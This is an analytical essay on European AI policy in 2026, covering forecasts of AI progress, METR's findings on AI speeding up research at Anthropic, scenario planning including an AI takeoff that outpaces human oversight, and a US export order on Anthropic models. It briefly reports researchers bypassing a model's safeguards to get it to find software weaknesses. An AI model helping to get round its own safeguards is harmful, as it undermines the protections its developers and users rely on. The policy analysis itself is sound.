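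Software is the obvious place to look for larger effects because programmers adopted agents early. Narayanan divides their work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that somebody is accountable for. He estimates that writing code was perhaps a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly and the rest stayed the same, a team would finish 50% more projects in the same time, which is a large gain but much smaller than the tenfold increase some people expect.

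That estimate assumes that people will keep making the decisions and delivering the work. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the dispute depends entirely on whether AI can eventually do everything people can, including managing other AI systems. If it can, there may be no human work left to slow AI's spread. Narayanan and his colleagues reply with tests of open-ended work. In one, Kapoor and colleagues had frontier agents write AI research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected.

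They attribute AI's uneven progress to differences in how easy answers are to check. A computer can verify a mathematical proof but can't check whether a research question was worth asking. This distinction fits the results of 2026 well. But in July Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere near the great creative leaps of human science, and AI's proofs since then have made that judgement look mistaken, at least in mathematics.

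The economic data of 2026 fit the theory, but they might look much the same in the early years of a faster change. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the essayist oliviahelens says Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but objects that this is the wrong question. The version on the forum LessWrong adds that gradual effects don't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. A government planning its security or its schools can't ignore this objection for as long as an economic forecaster, who can reasonably do so for a decade.

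### What the theory's authors want governments to do

Thompson, a journalist, accepted the argument about jobs and rejected the one about safety. Kapoor and Narayanan answer him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, where they concede that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A criminal can use a better hacking tool on the day it comes out.

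Slow diffusion does not justify delaying defences and may be a reason to hurry, because the organisations that need protecting are slow to adopt new technology. Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk. They want governments to fund AI-assisted security tests for these organisations, pay experts to find weaknesses, and improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They prefer these measures to restricting who may release powerful models, because they expect others to match any dangerous capability within months.

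In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend more technical expertise in government, early warning systems, mandatory incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They think these measures would all help, whatever AI turns out to be. They also favour competition and open models but admit these could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they want policymakers to improve their "readiness to change course".

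European policy matches some of the essay's recommendations. The AI Act already covers incident reporting, and the adoption strategies promote training and data sharing. But the law also labels whole fields such as hiring or insurance "high-risk", which the essay describes as a mistake because tasks within one field can differ more than the fields do.

The strategies depart further from the theory in what they measure. Given Finland's growth, France's target of 80% adoption among small and medium-sized firms may be easy to reach. But adopting a tool is quicker than reorganizing work around it. If AI follows the same pattern as the electric motor, France could meet its target and see little extra productivity because firms had bought the tools but kept their old ways of working. A target for retrained staff or redesigned services would be harder to measure but closer to what matters in the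 theory.

The theory also gives governments a reason to adopt AI slowly in their own offices, so "AI first" is a poor summary of its advice. New York City introduced a chatbot that told businesses to break the law, which Narayanan and Kapoor blame on inadequate testing. They also warn against too much caution, because people who can't get help from a public service will ask a commercial chatbot about their taxes or benefits.

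The largest difference is that Kapoor and colleagues plan to test regularly whether agents can do open-ended AI research, as an early warning that their own theory may be about to fail. They also say that adapting to advanced AI will take "dramatic institutional change". European strategies are also based on the expectation of bottlenecks, but they contain no comparable test and little institutional change. An official who cites the theory to defend a plan made up only of adoption measures is leaving out both.

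### Declining the race on principle

Some Europeans support adoption because they think it is a mistake to join the competition to build the most powerful models. Caudron, a Belgian technology writer, argues this in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, a response to *Europe 2031*. In that fictional scenario from June 2026, Europe invests too little in AI and has almost fallen apart by 2031. *Europe 2031* calls for a huge expansion of data centres, with lighter rules in special zones. Caudron would rather run a "marathon" towards the best use of AI in the economy and society.

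He compares a frontier model to a Ferrari in Paris. A city that wants better transport has more use for buses, cargo bikes and small electric cars, and he thinks most firms and public offices would do just as well with last year's AI model. The official adoption strategies mostly assume this without arguing for it. The assumption is plausible for translating letters or sorting invoices, where the task stays the same, but much less plausible for cyber defence, where an attacker may have a newer model than the defender.

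Caudron's second argument is that building more European data centres would make Europe more dependent on the United States, because the data centres would run on American chips and the frontier models would come from American companies subject to American law. He doesn't believe any guarantee of access could be reliable under those conditions. The loss of access to some American models in June, a day after *Europe 2031* came out, makes that worry hard to dismiss.

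But a continent that only uses AI depends on suppliers too, and it has more to lose as it adopts more. Caudron argues that no superpower could risk using AI as a weapon of domination, because doing so would bring down the whole world order. That may be true of an open attack, but a supplier can also raise its prices, keep its best model for domestic customers or delay a release by six months without bringing down the world order.

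He proposes using open-weight models for everyday work. Anyone can download these and run them on their own computers, so no supplier can switch off a copy that a hospital already has. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because Europe would still need chips to run the models and someone to keep publishing better ones. The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, which could stop releasing them whenever they or their government decide to.

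## The case against the framing: fast progress and unequal stakes

Critics of the normal-technology framing argue that AI has improved faster than almost anyone forecast, and that a country could lose far more by being unprepared than the modest sum it would waste on unnecessary preparation. Their case depends on both claims, because a government could safely leave advanced AI out of its plans if the technology improved slowly or if being unprepared did little harm. Both claims can be true even if technologies usually do take decades to spread.

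### Forecasts and what happened

In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he checked that article, and the formal forecasts he and others had made since, against what had happened. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events) and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic.

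The first two forecasts in the table are his own, and they were higher than most.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming contest | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
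| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a maths problem as famous as the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

The last forecast, the median answer from more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024, was probably wrong by almost three decades. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem about the equations that describe how fluids flow less than two years after the survey. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

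One of his mistakes was to treat a rise in test scores from 2% to 4% as small. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, that rise is as large as one from 10% to 20%, and a forecast of two more points each year will soon be far too low.

Todd had argued for fast progress before he scored the forecasts, and he chose which ones to include. The errors on maths and programming are also not independent, since both mostly reflect the same improvement at problems whose answers a computer can check. But if forecasters had generally been right, only a very odd selection of forecasts would show errors this large.

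Most of the same people, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. Revenue is the main economic figure that beat expectations. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the leading developers' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. Even so, $100 billion in revenue is less than a tenth of a percent of world output, and he thinks his forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may be too high.

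Recent progress gives European ministries a reason to doubt that short timelines are just sales talk. *AI 2027*, an American scenario in which AI automates its own research, looked extreme when it came out in April 2025. Todd cites an estimate that events have since moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Its most dramatic events are still in the future, so only its account of the build-up has been tested.

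### What the loss data measure

Test scores become useless once models answer nearly everything correctly, so researchers also look at a more basic measure. Before a model learns to hold a conversation or write software, its developer trains it to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this:

loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

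With natural logarithms, a model that always gives the right token a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.39, and one that always gives it 50% has a loss of 0.69. Perplexity converts the loss into a number of equally likely options. A perplexity of four means the model's uncertainty equals that of a choice among four equally likely tokens.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the perplexity of 13 of its models on the same sample of its own code. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%.

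AI isn't necessarily becoming more capable seven times as fast. Two broader indices of capability show no such speedup, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more tokens, for example when they reason at length before answering.

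Capability can also jump while loss stays roughly the same. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

Another explanation for the break is that OpenAI was catching up. According to the forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then use chips it already had for larger training runs. This would explain the timing of the break well. Its size is harder to explain, because nine months at the new rate reduce the loss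 as much as five years at the old one. But the old rate includes the years when OpenAI was stuck, so it may understate normal progress. More data from other developers would help test this explanation, and a continued fall in the loss through 2027 would be difficult to explain as catching up.

The measure matters to European policy because developers have proposed using it to slow themselves down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies agree on limits for loss and cross each one only when they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's own curve, which also falls, and listed drawbacks. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a company could obey the limit and put more effort into reinforcement learning. Von der Leyen's promised meeting on pacing the frontier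 would have to deal with this problem.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates an acceleration in AI progress to the arrival of models that reason before answering, but its fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML V2, shows only a steady trend. That test gives models five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not been training models for those conditions.

### AI's part in AI research

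Narayanan exempts AI that improves itself from his theory, and the official growth estimates omit that possibility. METR looked for signs of it at Anthropic, a leading developer, where a small team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 people and studied results from released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that growth in compute did not explain the change.

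METR tentatively attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to help from AI. If Anthropic's pace has risen from 1 to 2, it would be only 1.2 without that help. The total speed-up could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the tests, and it falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This would be important evidence against the theory of slow diffusion if outsiders could check it. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's investigators found most informative. Readers have to trust the investigators' judgement, although wishful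 thinking is less likely because they had not expected such a large effect.

Anthropic also reports that its staff merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. More code doesn't necessarily mean more research, but the METR researcher Thomas Kwa argues in one of the organisation's *Notes* (2026) that this plausibly makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. According to another note in the series, however, human maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic checks in a standard programming test.

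The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, doubts that AI assistance caused the faster progress. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody attributed that to AI programmers. Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, perhaps because it adopted the same training method a year later. If so, its pace should now level off, as OpenAI's did. If instead AI is doing more of the research with each new model, progress at both companies should keep accelerating. The loss data from OpenAI might be the first sign of this, but the capability indices don't yet support it.

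In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, and as moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. That would depend on how quickly new ideas became harder to find.

There is already some disagreement about whether companies would notice their models getting close to automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. More broadly, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to test as they grow.

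AI probably spreads fastest in AI companies. Their work is mostly software, their staff are enthusiasts, and they don't need a regulator's approval to change how they work. If AI tools doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, that would be little evidence of what the same tools would do for a hospital. The hospital would get better models sooner, but it would still need time to reorganise. The evidence of 2026 seriously weakens any forecast that AI will remain roughly as it is, but it doesn't show how long a large economic effect would take to follow.

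### Preparing for something unlikely

A planner who finds all this inconclusive can still have good reason to prepare. Suppose preparation costs C, would avoid a loss of L if transformative AI arrived soon, and the chance of that is p. Preparing makes sense if:

p × L > C

L is only the part of the damage that preparation would prevent. If the transition would cost Europe €1 trillion in lost output and emergency spending, and good plans would save a tenth of that, L is €100 billion. A €2 billion programme of monitoring, crisis exercises and specialist staff would be worthwhile at any probability above 2%.

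| Cost (C) | Loss avoided (L) | Chance (p) | p × L | Prepare? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €2 billion | €100 billion | 10% | €10 billion | Yes |
| €2 billion | €100 billion | 1% | €1 billion | No |
| €2 billion | €10 billion | 10% | €1 billion | No |
| €200 billion | €100 billion | 10% | €10 billion | No |
| €200 billion | €3,000 billion | 10% | €300 billion | Yes |

These numbers are invented, but in general cheap measures pass the test for almost anyone who doesn't rule out transformative AI, while expensive ones pass only if the probability is high or the potential loss is enormous. The €200 billion is roughly what the Commission expects an expansion of Europe's data centres to cost by 2036. Data centres would be useful even if AI progressed slowly, so a fair calculation would count only the cost that ordinary demand wouldn't repay.

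As critics can point out, p and L are guesses, and the 2054 forecast shows how bad expert guesses can be. This hardly matters for a €2 billion programme, since a planner only has to decide whether the chance is above 2%. It matters a great deal for a €200 billion programme, because well-informed people's estimates differ enough to change the answer.

False alarms also waste money and reduce trust. In 2009 the French government ordered 94 million doses of swine flu vaccine. The pandemic turned out to be mild, fewer than one person in ten took the vaccine, and critics mocked the health minister for overreacting. Over the next decade the state let its stock of surgical masks shrink from about a billion to under 120 million, and France ran short when Covid arrived. The ridicule was probably not the only reason the stock shrank, but it can't have made the spending easier to defend.

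Preparation can do damage of its own, too, as Narayanan and Kapoor warn about drastic controls on AI. The rule then needs another term for the harm (H) that a measure does if transformative AI doesn't arrive:

p × L > C + (1 − p) × H

In the first row of the table, H was zero. If the same programme included restrictions that cost the economy €15 billion in the slow case, the right-hand side would be 2 + 0.9 × 15, or €15.5 billion, and the €10 billion benefit would no longer cover it. H is almost zero for crisis exercises but could be large for emergency limits on who may develop AI.

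The most awkward objection is that the same reasoning can justify almost anything. A one-in-a-million chance of losing €1,000 trillion has an expected cost of €1 billion, so anyone who describes a large enough catastrophe can argue for spending €1 billion to prevent it. The reasoning can also support opposite policies. Someone who fears dependence on America would build data centres as fast as possible, while someone who fears losing control of AI would slow their construction.

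A partial answer is to ignore probabilities so small that no evidence could support or refute them. The probability of AGI in the early 2030s isn't one of these, because there are trends, surveys and forecasting records to argue about. This answer doesn't resolve the conflict between different dangers, and neither can any single value of p. It also doesn't settle when to act, because a government can sometimes wait for better evidence. Waiting is sensible for a crisis exercise that officials can arrange in three months, but it is a poor plan for a power line that takes eight years to build.

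### Five futures and twenty options

Scenario planners try to avoid arguing about p by looking for measures that help in very different circumstances. The Centre for Future Generations tests its proposals against five futures:

- In **Plateau**, data run short, AI agents stay unreliable, and Europe catches up while companies adopt the models that exist.
- In **Big AI**, progress continues at today's pace, but a few companies dominate and can restrict access or raise prices.
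- In **Arms Race**, the United States and China treat AI as a contest for power and press Europe to take sides.
- In **Diplomacy**, a serious incident or convincing evidence of danger leads governments to negotiate safety rules and perhaps a pause.
- In **Takeoff**, AI automates its own research and improves so fast that people struggle to oversee it.

The Centre began with more than forty possible measures. Evaluators judged each one's urgency, political feasibility, difficulty to carry out, and effectiveness in each future. They also stated how confident they were in recommending it and picked their ten favourites. The Centre kept the twenty measures that did well across the futures, giving extra weight to confidence and top-ten votes, and flagged any that at least three evaluators thought had a serious downside in some future.

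The list includes hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, AI-based cyber defence for critical infrastructure, research on making models safe, a secure public data centre, and a tax system that could still raise enough revenue if machines replaced many workers. Most of these are fairly easy to defend to someone who expects AI progress to plateau, which answers much of the worry about false alarms. It is also harder to justify anything with a frightening story when each measure has to be of some use even if the story doesn't come true.

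However, the method favours measures that are moderately useful in every future over those that are very useful in only one. Suppose one measure is worth 3 points in all five futures, and another is worth 20 in Takeoff and nothing elsewhere. The second averages 4 points if every future is equally likely, but only 2 if Takeoff has a 10% chance. A planner therefore still needs a probability, p, to choose between them. The Centre acknowledges that it put robust and politically feasible measures ahead of those that suit one scenario.

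This may be why so much of the list is familiar. Half of the twenty measures aren't specific to AI, and economists had recommended some of them, such as a single European capital market, for years. The finance ministers' note of September 2026 reached similar conclusions from a forecast of 1% extra productivity over five years. This agreement makes the reforms look sensible, but it also means that adopting them would be little evidence that a government had taken Takeoff seriously.

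The ratings are of limited use for setting priorities. The Centre rates six measures as very urgent and the other fourteen as urgent, so a minister who can fund only five has little basis for choosing them. Evaluators scored each measure separately, yet the Centre tells governments not to adopt only some of them because they depend on one another. Even if every measure scores well, the package can still cost too much, or fail because one difficult measure, such as the capital market, is never carried out.

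### *Europe 2031*

*Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and describes a single future in detail. A group of seven researchers, think-tank staff and investors published it on 11 June 2026. It follows two fictional characters, a Commission official who can't persuade her superiors to take AI seriously and a European who founds a successful start-up in Silicon Valley. The story runs from the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 to March 2031, with an epilogue in 2034.

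Europe 2031's *About* (2026) argues that Europeans held three comfortable hopes that were wrong from the start: that AI would blow over, that its risks would not materialise, and that cleverness could replace hard trade-offs. The third is most relevant to official strategy, because a plan to win at industrial AI without frontier models could be an example of it. The plan could also be a sound use of Europe's strengths, as its supporters believe.

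Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* and Schaefer (2026), in *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, describe how the decline unfolds:

1. AI becomes essential to the economy within a few years, but Europe has too few data centres and depends on foreign models. The gap with the United States grows from about 16 gigawatts of computing capacity to more than 200.
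2. America leads in AI for mental work and China in AI for physical work.
3. Washington rations Europe's access to computing power.
4. American AI companies buy European carmakers and convert the car plants to make robots.
5. Europeans lose jobs to AI while most of the profits go abroad, which leads to a new eurozone crisis and growing hostility to the EU.
6. The American vice president demands control of ASML in return for continued access to computing power, and Europe gives in.

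The whole scenario is less likely than any single step in it. If each of the six steps had an 80% chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of all six would be about 26%. At 60% each, it would be under 5%. The scenario can still be useful, because Europe could suffer badly from the first three steps alone or reach a similar result by another route. The authors call it a plausible scenario rather than a prediction.

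Within two days of the publication of *Europe 2031*, the US government demanded that Anthropic cut off foreign users from its Fable model, an event the story had set in 2029. Schaefer found people discussing the story throughout Brussels technology circles and at AI conferences across the continent. "For many people, we said the quiet part out loud," Daan Juijn told him.

Two of the authors had helped write the Dutch national AI plan, and one advises the German government on AI. People who expect transformative AI have therefore been close to official strategy for some time, which makes it harder to explain the official framing by ignorance alone. Juijn also co-wrote the RAND Europe report on AGI, so the warnings aren't all independent.

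### The bet on American data centres

Most of the criticism concerns the proposals for Europe. Under these, Europe would vastly expand its computing capacity, partly with American cloud companies, in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. It would also form a coalition with countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, and make it easier to dismiss workers while offering generous benefits and retraining, as Denmark does.

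Their target of 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2031 is almost the same as Snabe's. If demand grows as they forecast, that would mean about 55 gigawatts, up from about 2. Running continuously, those data centres would use around 480 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than Germany used in 2024. If demand grew more slowly, 15% would require far less, and a country that had built for the forecast would be left with expensive chips that soon become obsolete.

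Sarah Weiler, a doctoral researcher who studies how governments make foreign policy when evidence is inconclusive, objects that the story hides such assumptions. In *Europe 2031: A Response*, Weiler (2026) points out that other futures are just as defensible. Advances at the frontier might quickly reach cheaper models, and losing access would then hurt much less. A European building boom might also speed up AI development and weaken environmental and labour standards without reducing American power. One commenter replied that the story was meant to prompt action, like a fire alarm rather than a fire-safety report. Weiler agreed that stories can do that, but thought ill-considered action could be worse than none.

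Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe told Schaefer that public investment alongside American companies would create a false sense of security. He would rather build on chip-making equipment, chip packaging and specialised models. Risto Uuk objected on safety grounds and thought the authors had overlooked successes such as the Code of Practice. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe thought the portrayal of Commission officials as naive was unfair.

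The story gives Meyers some support. In it, Washington cuts Europe's share of computing power because there is too little for everyone, and a written guarantee would be least reliable during such a shortage. Juijn answered that only a few European companies can build data centres on the necessary scale, and that in the worst case Europe could cut the power to American data centres on its soil. The threat is real, but carrying it out would also shut down services that Europe's own hospitals and companies ran there. It would work best as a deterrent, and only if Washington had more to lose than Europe.

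Juijn offered a better argument against relying on regulation when he told Science|Business that the AI Act assumes American developers don't want to lose the European market. If computing power becomes scarce, they could sell all of it elsewhere, and the Commission's power to take a model off the market would be a much weaker threat.

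## How ready Europe is for transformative AI

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, as well as everyone abroad. By several accounts, it was the first export control on particular AI models rather than on chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). The order was an unplanned test of Europe's readiness, meaning the access, compute, public expertise, crisis plans and fiscal room it would need if transformative AI arrived soon.

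Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the main dates:

- On 9 June the company released both models, which are the same system with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations, which use it to find weaknesses in software.
- On 12 June the order arrived and took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.
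- On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again.
- On 30 June it lifted the controls.
- On 1 July Fable 5 began to return to users worldwide.

The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software weaknesses. Anthropic said weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China, could find the same weaknesses. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, Europe lost its best available model over an ability that anyone could get elsewhere.

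On the Sunday, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", as The News International's *EU commission reviews practical impact of Anthropic decision* (2026) reported. He called the episode a further illustration of why Europe needs more technological sovereignty, and said the Commission was examining the consequences for European users. The Commission could do little else at that point, because the AI Act lets the EU take a dangerous model off the market but does not let it force a foreign government to allow a model's sale.

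On 7 July the Commission followed up with an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. Its nine measures cover testing frontier models, getting access to them and managing software weaknesses. The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* reports that no new legislation accompanied the plan.

### What the shutdown showed

The June shutdown was a mild test. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so hardly any European hospital or bank could have depended on it yet, and Anthropic's older models kept working. Losing every American frontier model after several years of daily use would be far worse, and the June shutdown is weak evidence of how Europe would cope with that.

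Europeans were also fortunate that Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality. The company had to cut off Americans too, so American businesses had as much reason as European ones to want the models back. If AI companies learn to verify nationality, a future order could leave Americans with full access and Europeans with none, and there would be less pressure within the US to lift it. The partial return of Mythos 5 on 26 June was already closer to this, because only American organisations regained access.

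Anthropic and the US government negotiated the terms for restoring access. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his government had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026) in *Fortune*. The broadcaster DW lists a promise to detect and address security risks among the conditions. Anthropic also offered the US government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them and computing power for research. Its new safeguard blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often, including those from European customers.

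A contract with Anthropic would not have protected a European customer, because the company was obeying the law. A strategy that relies on other countries' models therefore needs an understanding with their governments as well as with the developers. It also needs a substitute that depends on neither. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* also concludes that a substitute is needed, and notes reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does. But a European power company may not see replacing an American supplier with a Chinese one as much of an improvement.

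None of this proves that AI is transformative, because governments also restrict exports of useful technologies that they don't expect to transform the economy. In the 1990s, for example, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, so foreigners got a version of the Netscape web browser with weaker security. But the official plans to use foreign AI in factories and hospitals assumed that the supply would continue, and that assumption failed for almost three weeks at the first sign of a security problem.

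### How Europe measures up

Most of the figures in the table come from Negele and colleagues, whose report for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations is the most complete assessment. They finished their research in November 2025, so some of the gaps may have changed since.

| What Europe would need | Where it stands | For comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power | About 5% of the world's AI capacity | United States about 75%, China 14% |
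| Frontier models | 6 to 12 months behind the best | Chinese models 3 to 6 months behind American ones |
| Public expertise | €46 million to start the AI Office | About €113 million to start the UK institute, and €273 million pledged in 2025 |
| Access for testing | Five months' wait for Mythos | UK institute among the first outside the United States |
| Crisis plans | None in the AI strategies for losing a major model | EU plans for pandemics and cyberattacks |
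| Tax and welfare | About half of tax revenue comes from labour | Less than a quarter comes from capital |

The normal-technology framing explains some of the six gaps much better than others, though it is easy to apply to all of them. A useful test for each gap is to ask whether a government that fully expected transformative AI would have avoided the same problem.

### Computing power

The 5% figure is rough because the database behind it covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputers and over-represents government machines. Europe relies heavily on public supercomputers, so its true share may well be lower.

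Electricity is a large part of the explanation. In 2023, European industry paid more than two and a half times as much for it as American industry. Approval for a new data centre takes about 48 months on average, and Europe's separate national grids make it harder to supply a very large site.

Treating AI as a normal technology did little to cause Europe's energy and infrastructure problems. High energy prices hurt European steelmakers long before companies began training large language models, and the Commission wanted more data centres whether or not it expected AGI. A government convinced that transformative AI was near would have faced the same grid constraints and slow permitting, though it might have started reforms sooner.

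Expectations may have had more influence on the size of the plans. Five gigafactories would hold about 500,000 advanced chips, while OpenAI alone expected to have well over a million by the end of 2025. InvestAI, the Commission's programme to raise €200 billion for AI, contained only about €7 billion of new public money. Those amounts seem reasonable for a technology that adds 1% to productivity over five years, but they are small for one that could decide the balance of economic power. A shortage of public money would have limited them anyway.

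### European models

Mistral's most advanced model scored 75.3% on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning in 2025, compared with 88% for the best Claude model at the time. The difference in revenue was much larger. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached $10 billion that June, while Mistral's revenue for all of 2024 was $30 million. Negele and colleagues infer that customers strongly prefer the best model, even when the next one is only months behind.

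The same lag in months also becomes more serious when progress speeds up. If developers now improve their models twice as fast as in 2025, a European company nine months behind is missing as much progress as one eighteen months behind would have missed at the 2025 pace.

Shortages of money and talent explain most of the gap. EU start-ups received about 6% of the world's venture funding for AI in the first half of 2024. Pension funds, which can wait years for a return, hold assets worth 32% of GDP in the EU and 142% in the United States. Only about 8% of the world's top AI researchers worked in continental Europe in 2022, although the region trains many more. These weaknesses also affect European biotechnology and software companies, so Europe's view of AI can't be their main cause.

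More recently, treating AI as a normal technology has become a reason not to close the gap. If AI is mostly valuable for what factories and hospitals do with it, as von der Leyen suggested in September, then Europe doesn't need an expensive frontier model of its own. But people who do expect transformative AI have also decided against making one the priority, because of the cost.

### Public expertise

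Britain has spent far more on understanding frontier AI than the EU has. The EU AI Office's starting budget was less than half the UK AI Security Institute's, although the Office has to supervise a market several times larger. The two sums may not cover the same length of time, so the ratio is approximate. Negele and colleagues also cite an estimate that at least 300 people work on AI policy and awareness across the institute and its parent ministry. The AI Office unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began.

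Britain exempted its institute from many of the usual civil service rules on hiring and pay, and the institute assembled a strong research team within three months. The AI Office has to follow EU pay scales and a slower recruitment process, and it has no mandate for defence or national security. France has given that mandate to its own institute, INESIA, but INESIA is a consortium of existing bodies with a less secure budget. Germany had no equivalent in late 2025.

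Of the gaps in Europe's readiness, the shortage of specialists who monitor frontier AI is the one most plausibly caused by treating AI as a normal technology. Any large European country could afford a few hundred of them, whereas computing power costs billions and takes years to build. Negele and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is a lack of political will more than a lack of talent. An official who expects AI to spread slowly has little reason to pay these specialists unusually high salaries, and can rely on surveys of how many firms use AI.

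Britain's example supports this, since its leaders were already worried about advanced AI when they set up the institute. Pay rules are a competing explanation. But the EU could have changed them for the AI Office, and the Centre for Future Generations considers hiring AI experts at close to industry pay necessary for carrying out most of its other proposals.

### Access for testing

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, spent much of 2026 trying to test Anthropic's AI model Mythos. Anthropic announced the first version in April and gave only selected organisations access because of its hacking ability. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA to get access, and Anthropic declined an invitation to a hearing, citing short notice. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Regnier then said the Commission would secure access if necessary once the AI Office's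 new powers began in August.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that by 1 June Anthropic had agreed to make ENISA the first EU body with access to Mythos. Part of the remaining delay was on the European side, because ENISA needed a secure way to use the model (Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). The American export order then interrupted the process, and ENISA did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September.

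By that time Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* cites an insider who says the British institute didn't get it either. OpenAI was much quicker, giving ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

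Treating AI as a normal technology explains only a small part of this delay. Europe could not control the developer's caution or the American order, and even Britain's early investment in testing did not guarantee it access to the latest model. But Europe could have prepared a secure place to run dangerous models before it needed one. The Commission's joint research service is now helping to build a testing platform, due by the end of 2026.

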